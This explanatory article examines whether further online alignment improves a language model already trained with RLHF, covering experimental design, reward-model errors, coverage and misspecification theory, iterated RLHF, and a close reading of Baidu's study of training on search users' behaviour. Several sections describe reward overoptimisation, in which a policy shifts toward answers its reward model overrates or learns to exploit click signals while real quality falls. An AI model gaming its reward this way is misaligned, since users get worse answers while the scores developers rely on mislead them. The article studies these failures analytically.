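# Does online alignment improve a model already trained with RLHF, and when is the gain too small to matter?

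## What does it mean to add online alignment to an RLHF-trained model?

Online alignment trains a language model further on feedback about the answers it currently gives. The feedback may come from paid annotators, another AI model, or the product's users. Developers usually add this step once the model already follows instructions and gives answers that people tend to like. Whether the step makes the model noticeably better depends on what "online" means in a given case and on which older model the new one is compared with.

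### From text predictor to RLHF model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then write fluently but still ignore a request, because predicting text is different from doing what a user wants. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

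OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. It hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.

Next, the contractors provided preference labels by ranking several answers the model had produced to the same prompt. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to give one an absolute score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Before training, developers commonly reduce the rating to which of the two answers was preferred. The label is relative, so the preferred answer may still be wrong, only less so than the other.

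People cannot label every answer a model produces in training, so OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, relates the difference between two answers' scores to the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when they differ by one point, and about 88% when they differ by two.

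The last step trains the language model itself, called the policy. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score based on how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. This drift is measured by the KL divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities for the same answers differ more.

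PPO is awkward to run because, as Dong and colleagues note, it keeps several large models in memory at once and takes a lot of tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, that needs no reinforcement learning. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), RLHF first uses the preference data to build a reward model, while DPO trains the policy on the data directly. For each labelled pair, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. Dong and colleagues count both methods as RLHF, so by their definition a model trained with either one can be the RLHF baseline that a further step has to improve on.

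### Three things called "online"

The word "online" has no settled meaning in this field, as Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) note in an appendix on the problem in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It is used for at least three different practices.

One meaning of online alignment is sampling answers from the current model while the scorer stays fixed. In PPO, the policy writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them immediately, so ordinary RLHF is already online by this definition. Gao and colleagues classify it that way for simplicity, but note that some researchers disagree because they think a frozen reward model cannot keep representing what people want. The same training method has also been labelled offline. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) cites the InstructGPT paper as its reference for the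 offline setting, in which the learner has a fixed set of labelled pairs.

DPO normally runs offline, on answers collected beforehand, but the algorithm doesn't require this. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, vary how many updates the trainer makes before it refreshes the copy of the model that writes the answers. Refreshing after every update is fully online training, never refreshing is offline training, and they call anything in between semi-online. "On-policy" describes answers that come from the model in its current state, though Lambert observes that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the same family of models.

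A fixed scorer adds no new human judgments, no matter how often the answers change, because everything it encodes about people's preferences comes from labels collected earlier.

Developers can get new human judgments by collecting labels in rounds. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic did this on a roughly weekly cycle. They had crowdworkers compare answers from their best model, added these comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies on all of it. They warn that their use of "online" is unconventional, because they trained a fresh model each round instead of continuing to train the same one. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. Dong and colleagues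 could not afford human labels, so they used a preference model in place of the annotators. Their rounds added no new human judgments, because the preference model had been trained on existing data.

The third practice is learning from live users. User signals include clicks, likes, thumbs-downs and choices between two answers on the screen. Many of these signals apply to a single answer, which makes them a different kind of evidence from an annotator's comparison. Lambert notes that some applications use this data to train future models, while others use it only to evaluate existing ones.

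A system can have any of these without the others. PPO against a year-old reward model samples fresh answers but adds no new information about human preferences. Anthropic's weekly rounds used feedback from crowdworkers and didn't need data from a public product. A company could also run DPO on last quarter's thumbs-up data, which comes from real users, without sampling any answers during training, and many of the rated answers might come from a model it has since retired. So a report of "gains from online training" is hard to interpret without knowing where the answers came from, who judged them, and when.

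### Replacing offline training, or stacking on top of it

Two kinds of experiment go by the description "online versus RLHF" or "online versus offline", and they answer different questions.

In the first kind, online training replaces offline training from the same starting point. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a careful comparison of this kind at Google DeepMind. Both arms started from the same SFT model and used the same form of loss and the same set of preference labels. The offline arm trained directly on the labelled pairs. The online arm first trained a preference model on those pairs, then used it to judge answers the policy produced during training. For the same amount of drift from the starting model, the online arm generally did better. This result is much more useful to a developer choosing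 a method for an SFT model than to one who has already finished RLHF. If that second developer used PPO, their model has already had online training of this sort.

The second kind *stacks* online training on a finished RLHF model and compares the result with that model. Only this comparison answers the question of whether to train an RLHF model further. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) posed almost the same question in *The Real, the Better*, where they took an RLHF model at Baidu and trained it further on the behaviour of search users.

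One experiment can contain several comparisons that are easy to confuse. Lanchantin and colleagues started every training run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model Meta had already released. They scored the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The starting model won 27.3% of the time, the offline DPO version 53.2%, and the fully online DPO version 83.1%. The case for replacing offline with online training rests on the gap of about 30 points between the last two. For a developer who has the starting model and is deciding whether to train it further, the relevant gap is the one of about 56 points between the first and the last. These figures don't show how much online training would add to the offline DPO model, because no run started from that model.

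A developer can add fresh feedback by continuing to train the existing RLHF model, or by going back to an earlier version and training again on old and new labels together, as Anthropic does each round. The practical question is the same for both methods as long as the resulting model is compared with the existing one.

### What a stacked claim has to rule out

Suppose a company trains its RLHF model further on fresh feedback and the new version scores well. Three control arms help to establish why.

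The obvious baseline is the RLHF model without further training. It has to be tested on the same prompts, by the same judges, and in the same period as the new model. Otherwise, gains that RLHF had already made over SFT, or the effects of a change in prompts or raters between the two measurements, could be wrongly credited to online alignment.

The next comparison arm is the RLHF model trained further on its *old* data for equally long, which controls for the possibility that any gain comes simply from more training. Tang and colleagues found that quality first rises and then falls as a model moves away from its starting point. An RLHF run that stopped before the peak would therefore improve with more of the same training. One that had already passed the peak would get worse, and almost any new data would look good by comparison, which is a reason to include the untouched model too. Training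 length can be matched by steps or compute. Tang and colleagues instead used KL divergence, because they treated drift from the starting model as the resource that training uses up.

An online model can improve simply because it was trained on more data. When Bai and colleagues first compared their online models with earlier ones, the online runs had about 20% more data and better settings. They therefore trained two new models with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the original models, models that picked their best answer out of several, and the online rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain. But because both policies were trained anew, the experiment tests replacing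 one RLHF model with another rather than adding online training to an existing one.

In the remaining arm, the company collects the new feedback once and trains the RLHF model on it as a fixed dataset. If this does as well as the full online procedure, the benefit came from the data itself, and the company doesn't need a system that updates the model as feedback arrives. Tang and colleagues tried something close to this, starting from an SFT model. They shuffled all the data their online run had generated and trained an offline model on it. This barely closed the gap with online training on most of their tasks, but it closed much of the gap on a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. The result can depend on the kind of data, so a developer would have to run this arm to find out.

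In a hypothetical comparison of the arms, raters judge 50% of the untouched RLHF model's answers to be good, 52% after more training on old data, 55% after offline training on the new data, and 56% after full online alignment. Roughly two points then come from extra training, three from the new feedback, and one from running the process live. Real effects will not add up this neatly, but a company about to build the live system would want to know that running it live accounts for only one of the six points.

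### How developers measure the gain

Most laboratory results come from side-by-side comparisons. A rater sees the old and new models' answers to the same prompt and picks one, or calls a tie if the interface allows it. The choices are then totaled over many prompts as wins, ties and losses. For example, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). Some papers use the choices to give each model a single Elo score, a rating method borrowed from chess.

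An AI judge can make the same comparisons far more cheaply, but it has its own biases. The order of the two answers can sway it, so Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair twice, once in each order. Answer length can also skew its judgments. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat models gave longer answers as online training went on, because the reward model tended to score long answers higher, and the researchers relied partly on win rates that correct for length. If the judge and the reward model share a bias, training can produce a measured gain that no user would notice.

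Baidu's annotators gave each answer an absolute grade of bad, medium, good or excellent. If a new model won most of its comparisons while both models' answers stayed bad, the grades would reveal this problem, which comparisons alone would miss. But the grades are coarse, so they miss improvements too small to change an answer's grade.

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users of its product to the old or the new model and compares their behaviour, such as how often they return or how much they write. The relative change in such a metric is called the lift. Because assignment is random, the test can give strong evidence that the new model caused the change in behaviour, but that change is only indirect evidence that the answers got better.

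All these figures come from a sample of prompts or users, and another sample would give slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval, such as the "give or take 3 points" above, is a range around the measured result, built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the two models were equally good. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as hard to attribute to chance. Baidu's team applied the sign test, which is one way to get a p-value, to its wins and losses. With enough users, even a lift too small to matter can have a very small p-value.

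## Why might fresh feedback teach the model something RLHF did not?

Fresh feedback can teach an RLHF-trained model something new if its reward model incorrectly scores kinds of answers that annotators rarely saw, or if the people who use the product want something different from what the annotators preferred. If neither is true, new labels mostly repeat the information in the old ones.

### How the reward model goes wrong

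A reward model learns from answers that an earlier model wrote, often the SFT model, and it is most reliable on answers like those. RLHF then shifts the policy toward answers that used to be rare. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 work, in which the trained policy's answers had become, on average, more than exp(25) (about 72 billion) times as likely as they were under the starting model. In an answer of 200 tokens (the word fragments that models write), this takes an increase of only about 13% per token.

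The reward model has to extrapolate when it scores unfamiliar answers, so it will score some too high and others too low. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, which shifts the policy towards the overrated answers and away from the underrated ones. Even if the reward model's errors cancel out across all possible answers, it can still score the trained policy's answers far too high. This can lead to reward overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

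New labels help correct the reward model's overrating of some answers because they concern the answers the policy gives now. When annotators compare pairs of these answers, the overrated ones lose more often than the reward model predicted. The developer then refits the reward model with the new comparisons included, and further training makes the overrated answers less likely.

### A worked example

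Dong and colleagues write RLHF's objective, with its KL penalty, in the standard form:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the policy and π₀ the reference model, usually the one that training started from. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's answers, and β sets the price of drifting. The policy that maximises this objective is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

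The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows that a wrong score can make an answer too likely or too unlikely.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and β is 0.5, so that one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 7.4. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives the highest score to C, a worthless answer that rarely appeared in its training data.

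| | A | B | C | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | |
| Reward model's score | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | |
| Probability before RLHF | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.650 |
| Probability after RLHF | 0.312 | 0.495 | 0.192 | 0.651 |
| Probability once fresh labels correct C's score | 0.382 | 0.606 | 0.012 | 0.797 |

RLHF has achieved almost nothing here, because the harm of giving C nearly four times as often cancels the benefit of giving B more often. A developer who looked only at the reward model's average score would think RLHF had worked, because that score rises from 0.725 to 0.940.

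Fresh labels expose the error quickly. The reward model's scores imply that people would prefer C to B 62% of the time, while the true rewards imply 27%. Pairs that could reveal this are also more common after RLHF. If annotators compare two answers drawn at random from the model, 31% of pairs contain C and a different answer, up from 9.5% before RLHF. Once the score is corrected, training from the same reference model brings the true expected reward to 0.797.

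If the reward model had scored C correctly from the start, RLHF alone would have reached 0.797 and the fresh labels would have added nothing. The possible gain therefore depends on how wrong the reward model is about the policy's current answers, which a developer can't infer from the age of the original labels alone.

### Coverage: which answers the labels include

Theorists call the problem with C a coverage problem. A dataset covers a policy well if it includes enough of the answers that policy might give. Where coverage is poor, very different reward functions can fit the existing labels equally well, because they disagree only about answers nobody has compared. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theory in which online DPO needs weaker coverage conditions than offline DPO. Online DPO can collect comparisons of answers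 the policy is becoming more likely to give, whereas an offline dataset must already contain them.

Sampling from the current policy is much worse at finding good answers that the reward model has *underrated*. If C in the example were really the best answer, with a true reward of 2, but the reward model scored it 0, RLHF would cut its probability from 5% to 1.2%. Only 2.3% of new pairs would then compare C with a different answer, so annotators may need many comparisons to discover that the model rarely gives its best answer.

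In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) call this reliance on the policy's own randomness passive exploration. They cite a result that the number of samples passive exploration needs can grow exponentially with 1/β. One remedy is to add a bonus that steers the policy towards answers it has rarely produced, but several existing bonuses fail to do this. Li and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, a common version leaves the resulting policies unchanged, and they propose a corrected one. A developer who only labels what the current model writes will therefore probably find it easier to remove bad habits than to discover new strengths.

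### When the models cannot represent the truth

Enough well-chosen data would fix poor coverage but not misspecification, where the model can't represent the right answer. A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces people's true preferences, and a policy is misspecified if no setting gives the best possible behaviour.

Assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation, Shi and colleagues compare offline DPO with two-stage RLHF, which trains first a reward model and then the policy. Both methods use answers from the reference model. The comparison also includes online DPO, which receives true preferences between answers sampled during training. The results depend on what each model can represent.

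| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Two-stage RLHF and offline DPO both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage RLHF does at least as well as either form of DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | Offline DPO does at least as well as two-stage RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | Two-stage RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
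| No | No, and one is more flexible | Either two-stage RLHF or offline DPO can win |

Fresh sampling has its clearest advantage when both models have the same limits. Shi and colleagues prove that the advantage exists by constructing a problem with three answers whose true rewards are 24, 12 and 0. The starting model gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 1. They restrict the policy so that the log-probability of the worst answer is halfway between those of the other two. If the policy favours the best answer, it has to rank the worst one second and the middle one last, so it can't express the correct order. There is also a cap on how strongly it can favour any answer.

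Offline DPO trains on pairs from the starting model, and a third of the pairs of different answers compare the middling answer with the worst. Those labels conflict with the rest, because the policy can fit them only by weakening its preference for the best answer. Solving the equations gives a compromise in which the best answer has a probability of about 59%. In online training, the conflicting pairs become rarer as the best answer becomes more common, until they make up less than 2% of comparisons between different answers. The policy reaches the cap, where the best answer has a probability of about 87%. It still ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, but it seldom gives either of them.

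Fresh sampling doesn't always help a limited policy. In another construction, two answers have a reward of 12 each and the third has a reward of 0. The policy has the same restriction as before, but the reward model is perfect. Annotators are indifferent between the two good answers, so both offline and online DPO leave each of the three answers with a probability of one third. Two-stage RLHF shifts probability toward one of the good answers and cuts the bad one to about 12%. The labels contained enough information for this improvement, but DPO didn't achieve it even with carefully designed online sampling.

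Shi and colleagues also ran small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), freezing some of its layers to weaken the policy or the reward model. They correctly predicted whether two-stage RLHF or online DPO would perform better. In practice, though, a company can't look up which row of the table its own models belong to. The theory shows that fresh answers can help a limited model even when the original labels were accurate, but it doesn't estimate how much.

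### Checking an answer can be easier than writing one

Online training often beats offline training even when a frozen reward model provides all the feedback. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is odd because passing human labels through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling more answers can't create any. They prove that online and offline training produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

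Swamy and colleagues find one explanation best supported, that checking an output is often easier than producing one. For example, it is easier to recognise that a summary has left out the main point than to write a good summary. A reward model may therefore learn a fairly simple rule from a limited set of labels, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that rule. Offline DPO has to find a good policy directly, among many more possibilities. They also report evidence against several rival explanations, including the idea that online methods merely stay closer to the starting model, but they don't rule these out completely.

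Shi and colleagues reach a compatible result by comparing how many labels each method needs. In their simplified two-token task, answers have d features, but people care about only k of them. With n labels, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k·log(d)/n, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. If k is much smaller than d, the reward model needs far fewer labels. DPO needs more because its policy must learn, at every token, how the choice will affect the reward of the finished answer.

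If this is right, a model should be able to get some of the benefit of online training without generating new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) test this idea in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Their method, DP3O, fits a separate preference model to the original labels and uses it to estimate how likely people are to prefer each answer in the existing pairs. It then trains the policy on a blend of those probabilities and the original yes-or-no labels, so that a near-tie no longer counts as much as an obvious win.

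In the controlled experiment, a larger reward model replaced the human annotators and also judged the results. Every method trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same 4,700 prompts. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds. The model generated eight answers to each prompt, and a preference model fitted to the original data picked the best and worst, so iterative DPO used no new labels.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
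|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues call the separate preference model "a key factor" in the advantage of iterated training, but they don't quantify its share. They describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but on these figures it recovers about half of the 9.4-point gap, with 42% less training time. It closes about 70% of the gap when the opponent is the base model's answer and about 40% when the opponent is the dataset's preferred answer. The unrecovered half is only a rough measure of the value of on-policy answers, because iterative DPO also benefited from choosing among eight candidates.

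A developer who used PPO has already had a separate reward model guiding the policy, so further training may not bring that benefit again. A developer who used offline DPO might get much of it from the labels they already have. Any additional benefit from new human judgments depends on what the old ones missed.

### What users want that annotators did not label

Live users may want something different from what annotators prefer. Annotators follow written guidelines and judge prompts chosen for them. They can tell whether a recipe reads well, but a user who cooks it finds out whether it works. Users also bring new topics, and their tastes change. In these cases, a reward model can predict its annotators' judgments perfectly and still train the policy towards the wrong target.

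In the three-answer example, suppose A is a short answer and B a thorough one, and annotators value them at 0.5 and 1.0 as before. Most users, however, are reading on a phone and value A at 1.0 and B at 0.5. Nobody wants C, and this time the reward model scores it correctly. RLHF on the annotators' preferences makes B the most common answer, so the average value to users falls from 0.775 to 0.685. Training the starting model on the users' preferences would raise it to 0.903. More labels from the same annotators wouldn't help, even if they judged more recent answers.

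A company can correct a reward model's mistakes about what its annotators prefer by hiring the same kind of annotators again, but it needs feedback from users, or from people much more like them, to learn that the annotators' preferences were the wrong ones to train on. Both problems can grow over time, and Meta has measured reward models getting worse with age in its chat products.

User signals also contain errors. A click may mean that the answer was useful, or that it was too vague and the user had to look further. If developers treat clicks as the true reward, the policy can learn to exploit them, just as it exploited answer C.

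### How repeated rounds can make the model worse

Further training can also worsen the errors it is meant to correct. In the first example, suppose the company runs a second round without new labels, using the RLHF model as both the starting point and the new reference. The wrong score for C then further increases a probability it had already inflated. The reward model's average score rises from 0.940 to 1.180, while the true expected reward falls from 0.651 to 0.488, well below its level before any RLHF. The two rounds together are equivalent to a single round with β cut in half.

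Fresh labels reduce the danger but may not remove it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in which a 7-billion-parameter model replaced the human annotators. In each round, it labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. The reward models trained on its labels were about 100 times smaller in the main experiments, so the researchers could compare the score being optimised with the larger model's "true" score.

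In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had drifted to a KL divergence of about 200 nats. Anthropic's ratio of exp(25) corresponds to about 25 nats, though such figures aren't directly comparable between models. By the fourth round, quality stayed positive even at high drift. The reward models matched the simulated annotator more closely, especially when Wolf and colleagues trained them on the labels from all rounds instead of only the latest batch. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

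Results depended heavily on which model each round started from, and restarting from the SFT model every time was the most reliable choice. When the latest policy was carried forward instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model, with the same way of combining labels, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to prolonged training, which made the policy's answers less varied and left later rounds little to learn from. Starting from a blend of old and new policies helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

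This result is a concern for a company that wants to add online alignment to its existing RLHF model, because that means carrying the latest policy forward. The policies in the experiment had only 410 million parameters and trained with a very light KL penalty, so a large commercial model may be much less fragile. Still, the results are a reason to keep the earlier SFT model and all the old labels, in case the RLHF model has already learned behaviours that new labels can't undo.

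Label quality matters as much as freshness. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with 45% of the preference labels flipped, which left the preference model close to chance accuracy. Offline DPO still had an average win rate of 38%. Iterative DPO's was 19% after one round, 13% after two and 11% after three, as each round trained the policy on more of the preference model's mistakes.

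## What did Baidu find when it trained an RLHF model on search users' behaviour?

After the Chinese search company Baidu trained its RLHF model further on search users' reactions, its human graders rated the new model above the old one, but GPT-4 did not. The human and GPT-4 ratings also differed on whether the earlier RLHF training had improved the model.

### What the search logs contained

Baidu Search can show an answer written by a language model above the ordinary results. Users may click on the answer, like or dislike it, or change their query. Jiang and colleagues wanted to train on these reactions because annotators' labels take time and money to collect. They also argued that users' preferences are varied and keep changing, so neither annotators' labels nor an AI judge's feedback matches them well.

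The team showed model-written answers to random queries at the top of the results page and recorded what users did, without identifying them. This gave about 100,000 triplets of a query, an answer and the behaviour that followed, measured as counts of page views, clicks, likes and dislikes. Page views are how often people searched for the query and the answer appeared, so they mostly reflect the query's popularity. Clicks show interest in the answer, and likes and dislikes are deliberate ratings of it.

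A few queries attract a great deal of activity, while most get at most one view or click. To stop the popular ones from dominating, the team replaced each count x with log(1 + x), which makes the step from 0 to 9 likes as large as the step from 9 to 99. They then divided each signal's range into equal levels and combined the four signals into one reward:

reward = (likes − dislikes) / (page views + clicks)

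Suppose an answer is at level 4 for likes, 1 for dislikes, 6 for page views and 4 for clicks. Its reward is 3/10, or 0.30. If clicks rise to level 6, the reward falls to 0.25, even though the team describes clicks as a positive signal. An answer that nobody likes or dislikes gets a reward of zero however many people click on it. In practice, the formula rewards net likes and uses page views and clicks to adjust for how much attention the answer received.

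### Two ways to train on behaviour

The simpler method, RLHBC (reinforcement learning with human behaviour through a classifier), keeps the RLHF procedure but replaces the reward model with one that predicts user behaviour. An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same query, which search logs rarely contain. Many queries are so specific that nobody repeats them, so the company has only one chance to show an answer. The team therefore trained a classifier on single answers. From a query and an answer, it predicts the level of each signal, and the formula turns these predictions into a reward.

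The second method, RLHB, drops the classifier and borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces imitations and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real examples. An existing reinforcement learning version of this idea imitates only the best answers, which here would be those with strongly positive feedback. There were too few of these, so RLHB uses answers of every kind and gives the generator the users' reactions to each one.

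During training, the language model acts as the generator. It receives a query and a written instruction that describes a behaviour, for example that the answer should get many likes and few dislikes, and then writes an answer. The discriminator estimates how likely it is that the triplet of query, instruction and answer came from Baidu's logs. The PPO reward is this estimate minus the usual KL penalty. The discriminator keeps training alongside the generator so that it can detect newer and better imitations.

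In a standard adversarial network, the best possible discriminator gives a triplet the score

D = p(logs) / [p(logs) + p(model)]

where p(logs) is how often the answer appears in the logs for that query and behaviour, and p(model) is how often the generator writes it. If the generator writes an answer three times as often as the logs contain it, the score is 0.25. If it writes the answer a third as often, the score is 0.75. Training therefore makes neglected answers more common and overused ones rarer until the frequencies match and every score is 0.5. (The paper prints one term of the discriminator's objective as 1 − log D, where the standard form is log(1 − D). Taken literally, that would drive the scores to 0 or 1, so it is probably a misprint.)

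The discriminator rewards an answer for matching the behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is favourable, so a poor answer earns a high reward if the instruction specified one that users would dislike. The method becomes useful only at deployment, when Baidu can attach an instruction for the most favourable behaviour to every query.

This works only if the model has learnt how liked answers differ from disliked ones. The discriminator might instead identify the generator's answers by their style, without using the behaviour, and the model would then simply learn to write like the logged answers. Asking the trained model for answers that users would dislike, and checking whether they were worse, would help to settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

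The adversarial training was also sensitive to its setup. When the team trained a discriminator beforehand and froze it, it couldn't replace a reward model, because it kept scoring the generator's answers at about 0.6 even as the policy changed. To keep the discriminator from overfitting when it was trained alongside the generator, they presented some highly rewarded examples to it as fakes. When these made up 50%, the discriminator collapsed and gave almost everything a score near 1. Sampling four or six answers at a time, instead of one, made training noticeably steadier. These checks tracked scores during training, so they don't show how much each choice affected the quality of the answers.

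### In what sense this was online

The experiments use one set of about 100,000 triplets, and the paper describes no second round of collection. Both methods sample new answers during training, but the policy learns from those answers before any user has reacted to them. "Online" describes where the behaviour data came from. Of the designs described earlier, the closest match is training on last quarter's thumbs-up data.

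Jiang and colleagues argue that RLHB could realign a model as soon as new feedback arrives, because its discriminator and generator train together and take user behaviour as ordinary text. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, and can't show whether a second batch of user reactions would have corrected errors introduced by the first.

### The six models

All the models came from an internal Baidu language model with 13 billion parameters. The SFT baseline had already been trained on millions of examples from Baidu's own platform. For the RLHF model, experienced annotators compared pairs of answers to random queries, and their reported consistency was over 80%.

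| Model | Starting point | Feedback used in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13B internal model | None |
| RLHF | SFT | Annotators' comparisons |
| RLHBC | SFT | User behaviour, through a classifier |
| RLHB | SFT | User behaviour, through a discriminator |
| RLHF+RLHBC | RLHF | User behaviour, through a classifier |
| RLHF+RLHB | RLHF | User behaviour, through a discriminator |

The team asked whether real user behaviour can align a model directly, without annotators' preferences (Q1), and whether training on that behaviour can further improve a model already aligned with those preferences (Q2). The last two models test Q2, the only question about stacking.

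GPT-4 Turbo compared answers in pairs, while human graders rated each answer on two of Baidu's own scales. On the quality scale, bad answers contain mistakes or irrelevant content, and medium answers are redundant or miss the user's main need. Good answers meet that need but lack qualities such as richness or authority, and excellent answers add depth. The satisfaction scale has three levels, with the middle one for answers that meet the main need but are badly presented, for example because they are too long or list too many items.

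The human win-tie-loss results come from the quality grades, not from direct comparisons of the two models' answers. A win means the new model's answer received a higher grade than the old model's, so differences too small to change the grade count as ties.

### The results over RLHF

| Measure | RLHF+RLHB | RLHF+RLHBC |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded good or excellent | About 7 points higher than RLHF | About 3 points higher |
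| Wins, ties and losses from quality grades | 19%, 75%, 6%; significant | 22%, 63%, 15%; near significance |
| Answers graded satisfied or partially satisfied | 9 points higher | Lower than RLHF |
| GPT-4's comparisons | More losses than wins; statistically equal | More losses than wins; statistically equal |

RLHF+RLHB did better than RLHF on every measure in the human evaluation. RLHF+RLHBC won more often than RLHF+RLHB, but it also lost two and a half times as often. The team concluded that the RLHB models were more promising for industrial use.

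The paper's text gives ranges for the quality grades rather than a figure for each model, but the approximate values follow from them. All five trained models had between 6 and 18 points more good and excellent answers than SFT. RLHF+RLHB was the only one to reach 60%, so SFT must have been at about 42%. RLHF was then at about 53%, with RLHB roughly level, RLHBC at about 48% and RLHF+RLHBC at about 56%. (This assumes that the reported percentages are percentage points and that 60% is close to exact.)

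On these figures, RLHF had already raised the share of good and excellent answers by about 11 points. Yet when the team compared RLHF with SFT query by query, using the same grades, they found the two "statistically equal", which means only that the test found no clear difference. Both results can be true. The share changes only when an answer crosses the line between medium and good, while any change of grade can count as a win or a loss. RLHF may therefore have turned many medium answers into good ones but also some into bad ones. Or it may have been better overall, but the test had too few queries to confirm it.

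Jiang and colleagues concluded that user behaviour can replace annotators' preferences because RLHB and RLHF received similar satisfaction grades. This evidence is weaker than they imply, because RLHF and SFT also scored about the same. Together, the results suggest that training on behaviour did little for satisfaction when it started from SFT. The 9-point gain appeared only when the same method started from RLHF, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

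### What was the baseline worth?

GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model to SFT 71% of the time, a significant advantage, but the human comparisons showed no significant difference. So in the claim that RLHB worked "on top of RLHF", "RLHF" refers to a model that human evaluators did not significantly prefer to SFT.

If the human comparisons are right, RLHF had not detectably improved the model before RLHB was applied. RLHF+RLHB might then be the first model with a clear advantage over SFT, and a developer whose RLHF had worked well couldn't expect the same gain. If GPT-4's comparisons are right, RLHF made the model much better and training on user behaviour added nothing measurable. Neither set of comparisons shows a significant gain from RLHF followed by a further significant gain from online alignment.

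The best evidence that both stages helped is the rise in the share of good and excellent answers, from about 42% to 53% after RLHF and then to 60% after RLHB. RLHB reached only about 53% when it started from SFT, so the earlier round of RLHF seems to have contributed something. However, the team reports no significance test for these shares, and the RLHF+RLHB model had two rounds of reinforcement learning, while the RLHB model had one.

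The training record suggests that the RLHF baseline may have been weak. The RLHF model's win rate, as scored by its own reward model, approached 95%, much higher than GPT-4's 71%, but human comparisons showed no clear gain. This could be reward overoptimisation, or the annotators who compared answers for the reward model could have valued different things from the graders who assessed the results. In either case, training on user behaviour might have helped mainly by repairing a poor round of RLHF, which a better reward model or an earlier stopping point might also have done.

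RLHBC had the opposite problem. Its win rate stayed around 40% during training, so the policy apparently never learnt to score well with even the classifier used to reward it. Its poor results may therefore reflect a failure of this training run more than a lack of useful information in user behaviour. The team suggests the classifier was sensitive to the distribution of its training data.

### Should one believe the graders or GPT-4?

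Jiang and colleagues trust the human graders more than GPT-4, citing earlier research suggesting that GPT-4's limitations and gaps in knowledge can make its judgments unreliable. This is a fair concern for a search engine, where an answer's value often depends on facts the judge may not know. The graders were also experienced in applying Baidu's criteria for a good answer.

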